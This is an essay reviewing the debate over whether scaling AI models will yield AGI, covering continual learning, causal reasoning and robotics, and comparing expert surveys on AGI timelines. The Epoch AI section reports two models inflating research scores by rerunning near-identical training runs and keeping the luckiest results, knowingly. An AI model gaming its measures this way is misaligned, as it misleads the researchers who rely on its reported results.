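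*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates the gap between the two kinds of evidence. At an 80% success rate, horizons matched to METR's chart were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the METR-style horizons from the models' general benchmark scores, so the exact ratios depend on that conversion, but no plausible error in it would close the gap.

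The doubt about planning is therefore much weaker now for well-defined work with a clear test of success, but it remains strong for work that requires deciding whether a plan is worth carrying out.

### Learning and remembering after training

Continual learning means gaining lasting knowledge and skills from experience without losing old ones. A language model of any size normally can't do this while in use, because its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, stay fixed until its developer trains it again.

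Structured episodic memory is a record of particular events, organized so that the system can find and connect them later. For example, an employee might remember that a client rejected a design last spring, why the client rejected it, and which later designs avoided the same mistake. Training a model on a million accounts of client meetings does not give it a memory of the meeting it took part in yesterday.

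New training can damage a model's old abilities, so training it more often isn't a simple solution. *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025) describes this happening to an assistant trained on new knowledge. Lu restored the lost behavior by having the assistant write its own answers while a second model graded them word by word, and proposes the method as a tool for continual learning. Still, a developer has to run this extra training, so the assistant isn't learning on the job as an employee would.

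People who expect scaling to work can answer that a model can remember without changing its weights, by saving notes and reading them before the next task, and that a larger model should make better use of those notes. That may be enough for facts, such as a client's dislike of green. The argument is less convincing for skills such as video editing, because notes are a poor substitute for practice.

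Progress on continual learning is hard to measure. The essay *Continual Learning* discusses an attempt to score AI on a range of human abilities and argues that AI was "at zero" on continual learning and long-term memory, which leaves no trend to extrapolate. METR's chart doesn't measure this progress either, because an agent could finish a week-long software task without getting any better at the next one.

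Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, thought in November 2026 that models still lacked basic learning abilities and that this made them less productive. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says GPT-6 can solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics but can't work as his video editor. This is one person's experience, but Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, so he has little reason to play down what models can do.

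Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, also said that AGI still needs continual learning, along with a general ability to predict how the real world behaves, according to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI*. So an industry executive sees a gap, as well as academics with a stake in new research.

*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a forum post from November 2025, makes the much stronger claim that language models have made no progress at all on continual learning, hierarchical planning, generalization or reliability. This claim is hard to accept for planning and reliability, since agents that failed at most day-long tasks a year ago now finish some week-long ones. It is at least arguable for continual learning.

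### Cause and effect

Causal reasoning means working out what would happen if somebody changed something, rather than noticing which things usually occur together. More data may not help, because it can be the wrong kind of data.

Suppose a drug does nothing, but doctors give it to 80% of patients with a mild illness and only 20% of those with a severe one. If both groups are the same size, and 90% of mild cases and 30% of severe ones recover, then 78% of the patients who took the drug recover, compared with 42% of those who didn't. A model trained only on data about who took the drug and who recovered will predict recovery fairly well, but it may wrongly estimate that the drug helps. Overall, 60% would recover whether everyone took it or nobody did. A small experiment that assigned the drug at random would probably reveal the mistake, but a million more records of the same kind wouldn't.

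The AAAI panel similarly argued that a system that only observes the world typically learns which things occur together, while one with a body can act, see what happens and revise its idea of what causes what.

One reply to the causal objection is that text contains a great deal of causal knowledge, including the results of millions of experiments. Another is that an AI system doesn't need a body to experiment. The panel conceded that embodiment is sufficient for learning causal models but "not strictly necessary". An agent that changes one line of code and reruns a test is running a small experiment, and agents now do this constantly. This makes the objection much weaker against agents than against a model that only reads, but it doesn't show that agents could work out the causes of a disease or a recession, where experiments are slow, expensive or impossible.

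### The physical world

The panel thought text was also a poor source of knowledge about the physical world, because writers leave out the everyday knowledge they assume readers share. Video shows more of it, but watching doesn't teach a system how to act, just as watching cycling doesn't teach a person to ride a bicycle.

Robots can practice in simulations, where more compute means more practice, and language models can write plans for them. The panel described both as active areas of research. It also asked whether simulations were realistic enough, or whether robots were "doomed to succeed" in simulation at tasks they would fail at in a real kitchen.

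The evidence since then doesn't settle the matter. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, predicted that by 2027 AI would be able to control robots well enough to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. If even that is still a forecast, general physical skill is presumably further off. But physical skill doesn't matter to anyone who defines AGI as purely cognitive.

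### Reasoning with guarantees

In sound formal reasoning, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. The panel called language models' reasoning "plausible", meaning that its conclusions are often right but not guaranteed. Scaling might reduce the share of wrong conclusions from 10% to 1% or 0.1%, but it wouldn't produce a guarantee.

People can't guarantee their reasoning either, yet they are considered generally intelligent. An unreliable model can also work with a reliable proof checker. Suppose a model writes a correct proof once in every 200 independent attempts. In 1,000 attempts, it has a 99% chance of writing at least one, and the checker rejects all the wrong ones. More compute allows more attempts, so scaling can produce proofs that are guaranteed to be correct, provided that a checker exists.

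The panel also wanted evidence that models could reason deeply, and results in mathematics have since provided it. In October 2026, OpenAI released its 722 papers, and one of its models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, in 88 hours. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) points out that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. This progress makes it hard to argue that models trained on text can only imitate shallow reasoning.

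The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, accepts that AI is starting to automate proof but finds very little evidence that it can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem without those abilities, so they may matter less than people thought.

Both have a point, since the models found very difficult proofs, but for problems that people had posed. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to guarantees, but even there a proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given. Someone still has to check that the statement means what it should. No comparable formal statement exists for good medical care or a fair court ruling. The panel wanted guarantees mainly for agents that work on their own, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and a proof checker is of little use for most of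 those agents.

### Whether AI can invent the missing methods

Scaling could also lead to AGI indirectly. If larger models become good enough at AI research, they may discover methods for continual learning or anything else they lack. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, takes this view. He told Patel that limits such as AI's need for enormous amounts of data would "melt away relatively quickly" once AI did all the research. This is a reason to expect AGI soon, but the doubters would still be partly right, because the final advance would come from a new method.

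Patel argues that AI research suits current models even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while AI companies mainly want to know what makes training cheaper or models smarter, which they can measure by experiment. Patel also thinks deep learning has needed little new theory. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, published in 2017. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes it could have been invented two years earlier, since many researchers had already identified attention, its central idea, as useful.

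Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objects that choosing a good measure is most of the work. A model trained to raise a score may do so without improving at what the score is supposed to represent. Patel replies that good measures already exist, such as a model's error in predicting text it hasn't seen, or the time it takes to master an unfamiliar video game.

Epoch AI tested the idea directly in October 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes giving 3,000 hours each on specialized chips to two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training technique that improved on a strong existing method. The models had no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. SDPO came from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen.

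| Model | What it knew about SDPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Nothing | 15% of SDPO's gain |
| Claude Fable 5 | Nothing | No real gain |
| GPT-6 Astra | Had memorized details | Highest score in the test, still below SDPO |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Had memorized details | Tried SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments |

By a more generous measure, Sol reached 35% of SDPO's gain. But Sol's technique made training much slower, and Sol seems to have copied it from older methods. The 15% figure comes from comparing the techniques after similar training times, and it excludes gains Sol got improperly.

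Those improper gains came from repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best results, which counts luck as improvement. Both models did this, and their transcripts show that they had identified it as a way to inflate their scores. Since the models could distinguish a real effect from noise, poor causal reasoning doesn't fully explain the failure. The failure supports Wu's objection because the models raised their scores without making the progress those scores were meant to measure.

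The newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had a description of the answer but still didn't match it, so the difficulty lay partly in carrying out ideas and not only in having them. But this was a single task based on a single paper. Owen and Bye also note that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

AI is helping people find new methods faster, but it hasn't yet shown that it can supply the missing ones by itself. According to Patel, METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Newsroom America describes the published study as heavily redacted, so its conclusions are hard to check. The *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that people still set research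 priorities and decide which results to pursue.

### What counts as scaling

In addition to larger models trained on more text, most of the progress since March 2025 relied on reinforcement learning, longer reasoning while the model is answering, tools and proof checkers. Each of these additions can reasonably count either as scaling or as something new.

| Method | Why it might count as scaling | Why it might count as new |
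|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Developers spend more compute on the same kind of network | The model learns from its own successes and failures, not only from existing text |
| Longer reasoning at run time | The model spends more compute on each answer | Models need special training to use the extra time well |
| Tool use | The model still writes text, some of it commands | Other programs supply abilities that the model lacks |
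| Proof checkers | More compute pays for more attempts | A symbolic program supplies the guarantee |

AAAI's report is inconsistent about which methods count as current. Its chapter on factual accuracy describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, step-by-step reasoning and tools, including formal reasoning systems, as part of the current state of the field. Its chapter on reasoning mentions "large reasoning models" under research challenges, alongside systems that combine neural networks with symbolic AI. Given this inconsistency within the report, the survey's respondents probably also differed on which methods they considered current.

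Data raise a similar problem. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, than better designs did. The main improvements, filtering out poor text and generating artificial text, are neither more data of the same kind nor a fundamentally new way to learn.

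If scaling means only training larger models on more text, the 76% look right so far, because AI companies achieved their recent gains in mathematics and programming in other ways. But their answer would also be much less interesting, since companies were already moving beyond pure text prediction when AAAI ran its survey.

If scaling instead covers every approach in use by March 2025, which fits the survey's published wording better, recent progress counts against the 76%. Reinforcement learning, reasoning models, tools and proof checkers all existed by then, and companies have since extended them without replacing the basic design. However, this progress falls short of AGI, and a respondent could have expected all of it and still thought continual learning would require a new idea.

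How much a respondent should have changed their answer depends on why they doubted scaling. Those who doubted it because models couldn't plan or handle difficult mathematics now have good reason to be less doubtful, but those who doubted it because models don't learn from experience have much less reason.

A respondent would also need to decide how to count methods that AI invents. If a scaled-up model discovers how to learn continually and its successor reaches AGI, people may disagree about whether scaling succeeded or a fundamentally new method was needed. The survey's wording doesn't settle this.

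### Who has changed their mind

It is unclear whether the panel's members have changed their views. Hoos, Horvitz and Russell discussed AGI in a video AIhub posted on December 12, 2025, but the accompanying article gives only their names and the topic. A second discussion, on reasoning, followed a month later, according to AIhub's *AAAI presidential panel* (2026). Both came before the mathematics of October 2026, so even a clear statement in either would be out of date.

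Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. In November he wrote that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years off, and that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's progress in mathematics was an important reason for the change. He doesn't think current models are nearly general, because he still considers them worse than people at almost everything. His forecast depends on AI research being one of the exceptions.

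Erdil expects the process to take longer, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. He gives a 10–20% chance that AI research will speed itself up over the next three years and produce extreme superintelligence, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil doubts that AI could keep making huge gains by using a fixed supply of chips and data more efficiently. If anything, this suggests that progress will continue to need more hardware and data, so it isn't an argument against scaling.

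His forecast also seems to have moved earlier. A 2025 podcast episode with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu was titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, which would mean about 2055. The title may only roughly reflect his forecast, and AGI may not mean the same thing as full automation, so the change may be smaller than 15 years.

The view of Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, is closer to Kokotajlo's. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government will arrive within a year if nobody slows development. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor is more skeptical. He told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised by the models' poor results on METR's open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America.

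Erdil expects that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online store. Testing this prediction could soon provide evidence about continual learning. People usually learn a new game within hours. If AI can learn unfamiliar games as quickly, one of the strongest remaining arguments against scaling will be much weaker, but the doubt about learning from experience will remain if AI needs long training on each game.

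## Other polls on scaling and on whether AGI will come

Three other polls asked researchers about AGI or scaling without asking for a particular year. In 2016, 75% of the AAAI fellows who responded expected AI to far surpass the best human minds eventually. In 2022, 17% of the natural language processing researchers surveyed thought scaling could solve every important problem in their field. In 2024, 51% of the AI researchers surveyed agreed that AGI is inevitable.

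### AAAI fellows on superintelligence

According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, AAAI sent a one-question survey to 193 of its fellows in March 2016 on behalf of Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI. Fellows are senior researchers, usually elected for contributions made over at least ten years. Etzioni asked when superintelligence would arrive, using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of it as an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every area, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. Eighty fellows (41%) answered.

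| When we will achieve superintelligence | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review as evidence that experts don't consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity. He described anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and 92.5% of the fellows gave answers that fit that description.

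Stuart Russell, one of those fellows, objected. He had chosen "more than 25 years" but was very worried about the risk. In their reply, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell point out that Etzioni hadn't asked whether AI was a threat. Müller and Bostrom had, and more than half of their respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI researchers saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Dafoe and Russell also argue that Etzioni's result was predictable, because more than half of Bostrom's respondents had already put the date for a 50% chance of merely human-level AI over 25 years away.

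They add that Etzioni could just as easily have written the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". That goes too far in the other direction, because a fellow who thought superintelligence had a 60% chance of ever arriving, probably late this century, had no better option than "more than 25 years". The option also covered everything from 2042 to the remote future. One respondent quoted by Inverse expected superintelligence to take "Centuries most likely. But not never."

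Etzioni responded that claims about AI risk should rest on data and his article had offered some. He apologized for quoting a fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he didn't defend his interpretation of the 25-year answers.

The 25% who chose "never" are a much larger share than the 9% who implied it in the 2018 attendee survey. Etzioni listed "never" as an option, while the 2018 respondents had to enter an absurdly large number to indicate this. His milestone was also harder, since someone could expect machines to do every human job and still doubt that they would ever be much wiser than the wisest person. Anyone who ruled out AGI should also have ruled out superintelligence, so probably no more than a quarter of these fellows thought AGI was impossible.

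None of the fellows expected superintelligence within ten years. That period ended in March 2026, and they were right.

### Language researchers on scaling

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, about six months before the launch of ChatGPT, and 480 people completed it. The published percentages cover only the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, roughly 5% of the about 6,300 people who met that condition.

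The organizers recruited respondents informally, by writing to a mailing list and to some senior authors, handing out stickers at a conference, and posting on social media; 37% of respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter. People in the United States made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main society. Nearly three-quarters of respondents were academics.

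Respondents agreed or disagreed, strongly or weakly, with a series of statements. Michael and colleagues offered no neutral option because they wanted people to work out which way they leaned. Respondents who couldn't do so could say that the question was ill-posed or that they knew too little, and the percentages exclude those answers.

On scaling, 17% of respondents agreed that "scaled-up implementations of established existing techniques" would be enough "to practically solve any important real-world problem or application in NLP", given computing power and data that could exist this century.

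This is a demanding statement. Michael and colleagues summarize it as the view that scaling solves "practically any important problem", but respondents saw only the full wording, which requires scaling to practically solve *any* important problem. A researcher who expected scaling to solve 95% of them should have disagreed, so the 83% who disagreed may include many people who had high hopes for scaling. But the statement concerned only language, and a system could solve every problem in NLP without being an AGI. Someone who thought scaling wouldn't be enough even for language presumably didn't expect it to produce AGI, so the result is consistent with the 76% in the AAAI survey almost three years later.

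Respondents disagreed about what else the field would need. Half thought some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as a diagram of a sentence's grammar, and 51% thought some would require strong built-in assumptions designed by experts. If 83% rejected scaling, at least 33% did so without considering explicit linguistic structure necessary.

More than 72% of respondents also agreed that the field focused too much on scaling, and they tended to be the same people who thought private companies had too much influence. Since only large companies could afford the largest models, some of the opposition to scaling may have come from concern about who controls research rather than doubt that scaling would work.

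### Language researchers on AGI

Michael and colleagues deliberately left AGI undefined and told respondents to use the term as they thought the community should. They expected some people to object to any definition.

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Understanding the potential development of AGI, and its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% |
| Recent large-scale modeling is a significant step toward AGI | 57% |
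| Automation by AI could plausibly change society this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% |
| Decisions by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war | 36% |

Most people who thought that recent models were a step toward AGI did not think scaling would be enough. 57% agreed that the models were a significant step, and only 17% agreed with the statement on scaling, so at least about 40% must have seen significant progress but expected existing techniques to fall short even on language. The two views are consistent if large models are one part of an eventual AGI.

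Respondents who considered AGI an important concern were more likely to think recent work was moving toward it (74%, compared with 37% of the others). Of all respondents, 23% thought AI could transform society but didn't think AGI should be a priority. Some of them may have thought specialized systems could do this, much as the 2018 attendees expected narrow systems to take over half of all paid tasks first.

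The question about catastrophe drew many complaints. Some respondents said they would have agreed if it had described something milder than nuclear war. Others objected to the idea that AI makes decisions, because people choose how to build and use it. Respondents in either group could have disagreed without expecting AI to be safe.

### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

After each group of statements, respondents also guessed what share of active NLP researchers would agree with each one. They chose from five ranges, such as 0–20%, and Michael and colleagues averaged the midpoints. The average guess for the scaling statement was 47%, compared with an actual 17%, which was the largest error in the survey.

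Asking researchers to guess their colleagues' views shows what they think their field believes, which can affect their behavior even if they are wrong. A young researcher may avoid a topic because they think reviewers won't value it, or spend pages defending an idea that most readers already accept. The guesses also show how conversation and social media can mislead people about expert opinion. Someone who had asked a few NLP researchers in 2022 what the field thought of scaling would probably have concluded that it was evenly split.

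| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling existing techniques will be enough for any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| Better data and more accurate models could solve AI's main ethical problems | 25% | 47% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some sense | 51% | 49% |
| The field focuses too much on scaling | 72% | 58% |
| NLP should draw more on neighboring sciences | 82% | 53% |

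People who have no idea what their colleagues think tend to choose the middle range, which alone would make unpopular views look overestimated and popular views look underestimated. The average guess for the statement about ethical problems was also 47%, when only 25% agreed, even though that statement has nothing to do with whether scaling works. Much of the 30-point error on scaling could therefore come from respondents not knowing their colleagues' views. Their correct guess that the field was divided over AGI isn't very impressive either, because the true answers were near the middle.

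The statements on linguistic structure and expert-designed assumptions provide a better test, because about half of respondents agreed with each, so people choosing the middle range would have been right. The average guesses were at least 12 points too low, so respondents really did underestimate their colleagues' interest in the alternatives to scaling.

The guesses may also have been right about the field, and the respondents unusual. For that to explain the whole gap, supporters of scaling would have to have been less than a quarter as likely as opponents to take part. That seems unlikely, but with a 5% response rate nobody can rule it out. Confidence also doesn't help to identify good guessers. Respondents who were completely confident in their guesses had the largest average error, 20.9 points, while those who were only slightly confident had the smallest, 18.5.

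Michael and colleagues add that people may answer such statements partly to send a signal. Those who believe that half their field is too enthusiastic about scaling may disagree with a strong pro-scaling statement to push back, even if they privately think it has some chance of being true. The same could have happened in the AAAI survey, whose respondents answered when companies were spending enormous sums on scaling. AAAI didn't publish any guesses by respondents about their colleagues' views, so there is no way to check.

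### Whether AGI is inevitable

In the summer of 2024, a University College London (UCL) team led by Cian O'Donovan asked AI researchers whether they agreed that "artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable". Of the 4,260 researchers in the analysis, 51% agreed or strongly agreed, 24% disagreed, and 25% chose "neither". Among those who took a side, 68% agreed.

The team did not define AGI because researchers dispute the term. When Tech Brew (2025) reported the result, it defined AGI as a system that performs as well as or better than humans at most tasks, but respondents may have had something quite different in mind.

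"Inevitable" is ambiguous too. Someone who gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving could reasonably disagree, because 90% isn't certainty. So could someone who thinks researchers are able to build AGI but governments could stop them. The 24% who disagreed therefore don't necessarily all think AGI won't come. Some respondents who agreed probably thought AGI was only likely. The statement also has no date, so someone who expects AGI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2300 could both agree.

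An earlier publication from the project, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), lists "a sense of technological inevitability in AI research" among its findings. That describes about half of respondents, since 49% did not agree. The first finding on the list, that researchers "do not speak with one voice", fits the numbers better.

The UCL team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Researchers wrote 3,718 answers in their own words, which the team sorted into categories. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), other misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Researchers who believed in inevitability tended to have different worries from those who didn't.

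| Main worry | Researchers who think AGI is inevitable | Researchers who don't |
|---|---|---|
| Hype | 2% | 10% |
| Existential risk or alignment (whether AI does what people want) | 5% | 1% |
| Privacy | 5% | 2% |

The first two differences are easy to understand, since people who doubt that AGI is coming will tend to see talk of it as exaggerated, and those who expect it have more reason to ask what it might do. The difference on privacy is harder to explain. O'Donovan and colleagues give its p-value as 0.00002, but they print the same value for two unrelated comparisons, so the exact figure is doubtful. Still, a gap of this size would rarely arise by chance in groups of roughly 1,900 and 900 people, the sizes expected if the written answers divided like the rest of the sample.

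All these percentages are small because each person could name only one main worry. Existential risk came first for just 3.4% of researchers overall, which the UCL team takes as a sign that researchers see AI as a normal technology. But someone who names a more immediate worry, such as disinformation, may also be quite worried about extinction. In the main series, the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome.

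Researchers who considered AGI inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed "as quickly as possible". This seems inconsistent with their greater concern about existential risk, but the two results may come from different people, since only about one in 20 of this group named existential risk or alignment.

### The dispute over asking researchers for forecasts

O'Donovan and colleagues chose on principle not to ask for dates. They object that the main series treats AI researchers as "possessing privileged access to relevant knowledge" about the future, when nobody has such access. They also think that asking experts for probabilities hides how uncertain and divided researchers are, and leaves no room for people who would describe the risks differently. They prefer polls such as AAAI's, in which scientists reflect on their own field.

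The UCL team's complaint about hidden disagreement applies mainly to how people quote forecasts. A respondent who gives probabilities for three different years reveals more about their uncertainty than one who ticks "agree". Anyone can also report the spread of opinion, which was very wide in the 2023 round of the main series. Agreeing or disagreeing with the team's own statement that AGI is inevitable is also a prediction, but one without a date or a probability.

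The complaint about privileged knowledge is harder to answer. Katja Grace, who runs the main survey series, concedes in the AI Impacts FAQ that researchers' predictions are inconsistent and unreliable. They change with the wording of the question and differ so much from each other that most must be fairly inaccurate, although the group's combined forecast might still be good.

Grace gives two reasons for asking anyway. The first is that people often claimed nobody working in AI was worried about existential risk, and the surveys proved them wrong. This is a good argument for using surveys to learn what researchers think. It doesn't depend on researchers being good forecasters, so it doesn't support their dates for AGI.

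Her second argument is that there is no alternative to guessing. A government that decides whether to regulate a technology or rush it is already acting on a guess about what will happen. Where no trustworthy model exists, Grace would rather have the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. This does support asking for dates, though not necessarily from AI researchers alone. LEAP also asks economists and people with proven forecasting records.

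Grace recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates that need more careful analysis, so both sides agree that nobody should rely on the exact figures. They differ more about what to do next. The UCL team wants policymakers to work on harms that already concern the public instead of speculating about the future, while Grace thinks the forecasts are a reason to investigate future risks urgently.

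The UCL team also argues that its results support the idea that people closest to a technology are more uncertain about it than people a step removed, but the evidence is thin. A quarter of researchers took no side on AGI, but the paper gives no comparable figure for the public. On a question about training data, 25% of the British public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of researchers.

Each side also criticizes the other's methods. Grace gives the UCL survey's response rate as 4%, against 15% for her own in 2023, while the UCL team reports 7.6%. Both UCL figures are correct, because 7.6% of those invited started the questionnaire and 4.3% were included in the analysis. Grace's 15% counts everyone who answered any question, so it is comparable to the 7.6%. Of those invited, 14% reached the last question in her survey and 5.3% completed the UCL one. By either measure, her rate was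 at least about twice as high. Grace also paid participants and checked the backgrounds of people who hadn't responded, and the UCL paper reports neither step.

People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely as average to respond in 2023, and they expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than others. A perfectly representative sample would therefore probably have given a slightly earlier date.

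Grace's other criticism was that the UCL team didn't explain how it chose whom to survey. This criticism is weaker now, because in its 2026 paper the team names the four subject categories and the dates of the preprints it used, and says it picked authors at random from the resulting list.

### Newer polls and the AI100 report

More recent surveys have mostly returned to forecasts or turned to risk. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed AI experts about their disagreements over existential risk, and defined AGI as AI that is better at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics than the best human scientists. A system could meet this definition without being able to do physical work and without the social skills that Etzioni's question required.

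The closest thing to a newer answer on whether AGI will come is from LEAP. In spring 2026, its median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of existing before 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. This doesn't mean that 80% of experts expect AGI. It is also compatible with the UCL result, since someone who gives AGI an 80% chance has good reason not to call it inevitable.

The third report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), published in November 2026, included a prominent assessment of scaling. AI100 is a Stanford project that asks a panel of experts to review the field every five years. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the 12-person panel, which included Toby Walsh, who wrote the 2017 survey, and Peter Norvig, who had contributed to the AGI chapter of AAAI's report (Constantin 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). Because the panel's conclusions are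 those its members could agree on, they don't show how opinion is divided among researchers.

The panel credits scaling with the main advances in generative AI over the past five years but concludes that it is running into shortages of data and computing power. It expects progress to depend more on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. The headline of Constantin's article describes scaling as "running out of road", which is stronger than the panel's own summary. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, quotes the panel as saying that the constraints are "shifting the frontier toward reasoning and inference-time compute". Inference-time compute is the computing power a model uses while it works out an answer, and some researchers would call using more of it another form of scaling.

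A shortage of data or chips is also a different objection from most of those in AAAI's report, because it implies that larger models would keep improving if companies had enough of both to build them. The AI100 panel is cautious about predictions, noting that few people foresaw five years ago where AI would be today, and that if the current pace continues, the next five years should be just as surprising.

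## Why the surveys agree or disagree

The surveys give different dates mostly because they used different question formats and respondents. The definition of the milestone matters less than one would expect. The polls in which researchers doubted scaling don't contradict the dates, since a person can doubt scaling and still expect AGI by the 2040s.

In fall 2023, the research center Imagining the Digital Future asked 231 experts and analysts how likely it was that scientists would agree by 2040 that AGI had been achieved. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) reports a poll that asked 138 researchers at a 2024 workshop of the machine learning conference ICLR how far away they thought AGI was.

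The table gives the main results, with waits converted to calendar years. Where the last column gives only a year, it is the 50% year.

| Survey | Who was asked | Milestone or statement | Question format | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Mixed groups, over 40% from AGI conferences | Most professions, as well as a typical human | Fixed probabilities | 2040 |
| Main series, 2016 | Authors at two machine learning conferences | Every task, better and more cheaply | Both formats | 2061 |
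| Etzioni, 2016 | AAAI fellows | Superintelligence | Four options | 67.5% after 2041, 25% never |
| Walsh, 2017 | Authors at AI conferences | Most professions, as well as a typical human | Fixed probabilities, with a list of years | 2061 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | Attendees at three AI conferences | 90% of paid tasks, as well as a typical human, by narrow systems together | Fixed probabilities | 2043 |
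| Zhang and Dafoe, 2018 | American public | Almost all relevant tasks, better than the median human | Fixed years | 2026 |
| GovAI, 2019 | Authors at two machine learning conferences | Over 90% of relevant tasks, better than the median paid worker | Both formats | 2060 |
| GovAI panel, 2019 | People who had answered in 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply | Both formats | 2076 |
| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | Language-processing researchers | Scaling is enough for any important language problem | Agree or disagree | 17% agreed |
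| Main series, 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | Every task; every job | Both formats | 2047; 2116 |
| Imagining the Digital Future, 2023 | Experts and analysts | Scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI exists | Likely or unlikely | 45% likely, 49% unlikely |
| ICLR workshop, 2024 | Researchers at a workshop on AGI | AGI, time from now | Poll | 37% after 2044 |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | Authors of AI preprints | AGI is inevitable | Agree or disagree | 51% agreed |
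| AAAI, 2025 | AAAI's community | Scaling up current approaches will produce AGI | Likely or unlikely | 76% unlikely or very unlikely |
| LEAP, 2026 | Experts from several fields | 90% of non-physical tasks, better than a 90th-percentile professional | Year, if it happens before 2100 | 2050 |

### The gap between 2043 and 2060

GovAI and Gruetzemacher's team both asked when AI systems would collectively be able to do about 90% of paid tasks. But GovAI's respondents gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2060, while the conference attendees surveyed by Gruetzemacher's team gave the same chance by 2043.

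The method of combining answers doesn't explain the difference between the surveys. Both teams fitted a curve to each person's answers, and the attendees' combined curve reaches 50% after 24.8 years, almost the same as their simple median of 25 years.

The choice of conferences also explains little of the gap, apart from the inclusion of HLAI, the Prague conference on human-level AI. Both teams drew on the 2018 ICML conference, so a few researchers may have answered both surveys. The attendee survey also covered IJCAI, one of four venues that the main series added in 2023. Grace and colleagues report that respondents from the new venues held similar opinions to those from the original two, so there is no sign that IJCAI's researchers are unusual.

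Question format accounts for more than half of the 17-year gap. The attendees got only fixed-probabilities questions, which tend to produce earlier dates, while about half of GovAI's respondents got fixed-years questions. The GovAI respondents who got fixed-probabilities questions gave 2050, which reduces the gap to seven years.

The HLAI attendees account for most of the rest. They made up 27% of the sample and expected to wait about half as long for this milestone as similar people in Stockholm. Removing them would lengthen the typical wait from 25 years to about 30, a rough estimate based on their share of the sample and the regression coefficient of −0.676 (25 × e^(0.27 × 0.676) ≈ 30). This fits the reported median of 15 years for HLAI attendees, which is half of 30.

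| Group | 50% year | Years from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI, fixed-years question | 2070 | 51 |
| GovAI, both formats | 2060 | 41 |
| GovAI, fixed-probabilities question | 2050 | 31 |
| 2018 attendees, Stockholm only (estimate) | 2048 | 30 |
| 2018 attendees, all | 2043 | 25 |
| 2018 attendees, HLAI only | 2033 | 15 |

After both adjustments, the two surveys differ by about two years in the predicted date and one year in the predicted wait. Each figure is based on fewer than 150 people, so differences this small could be due to chance.

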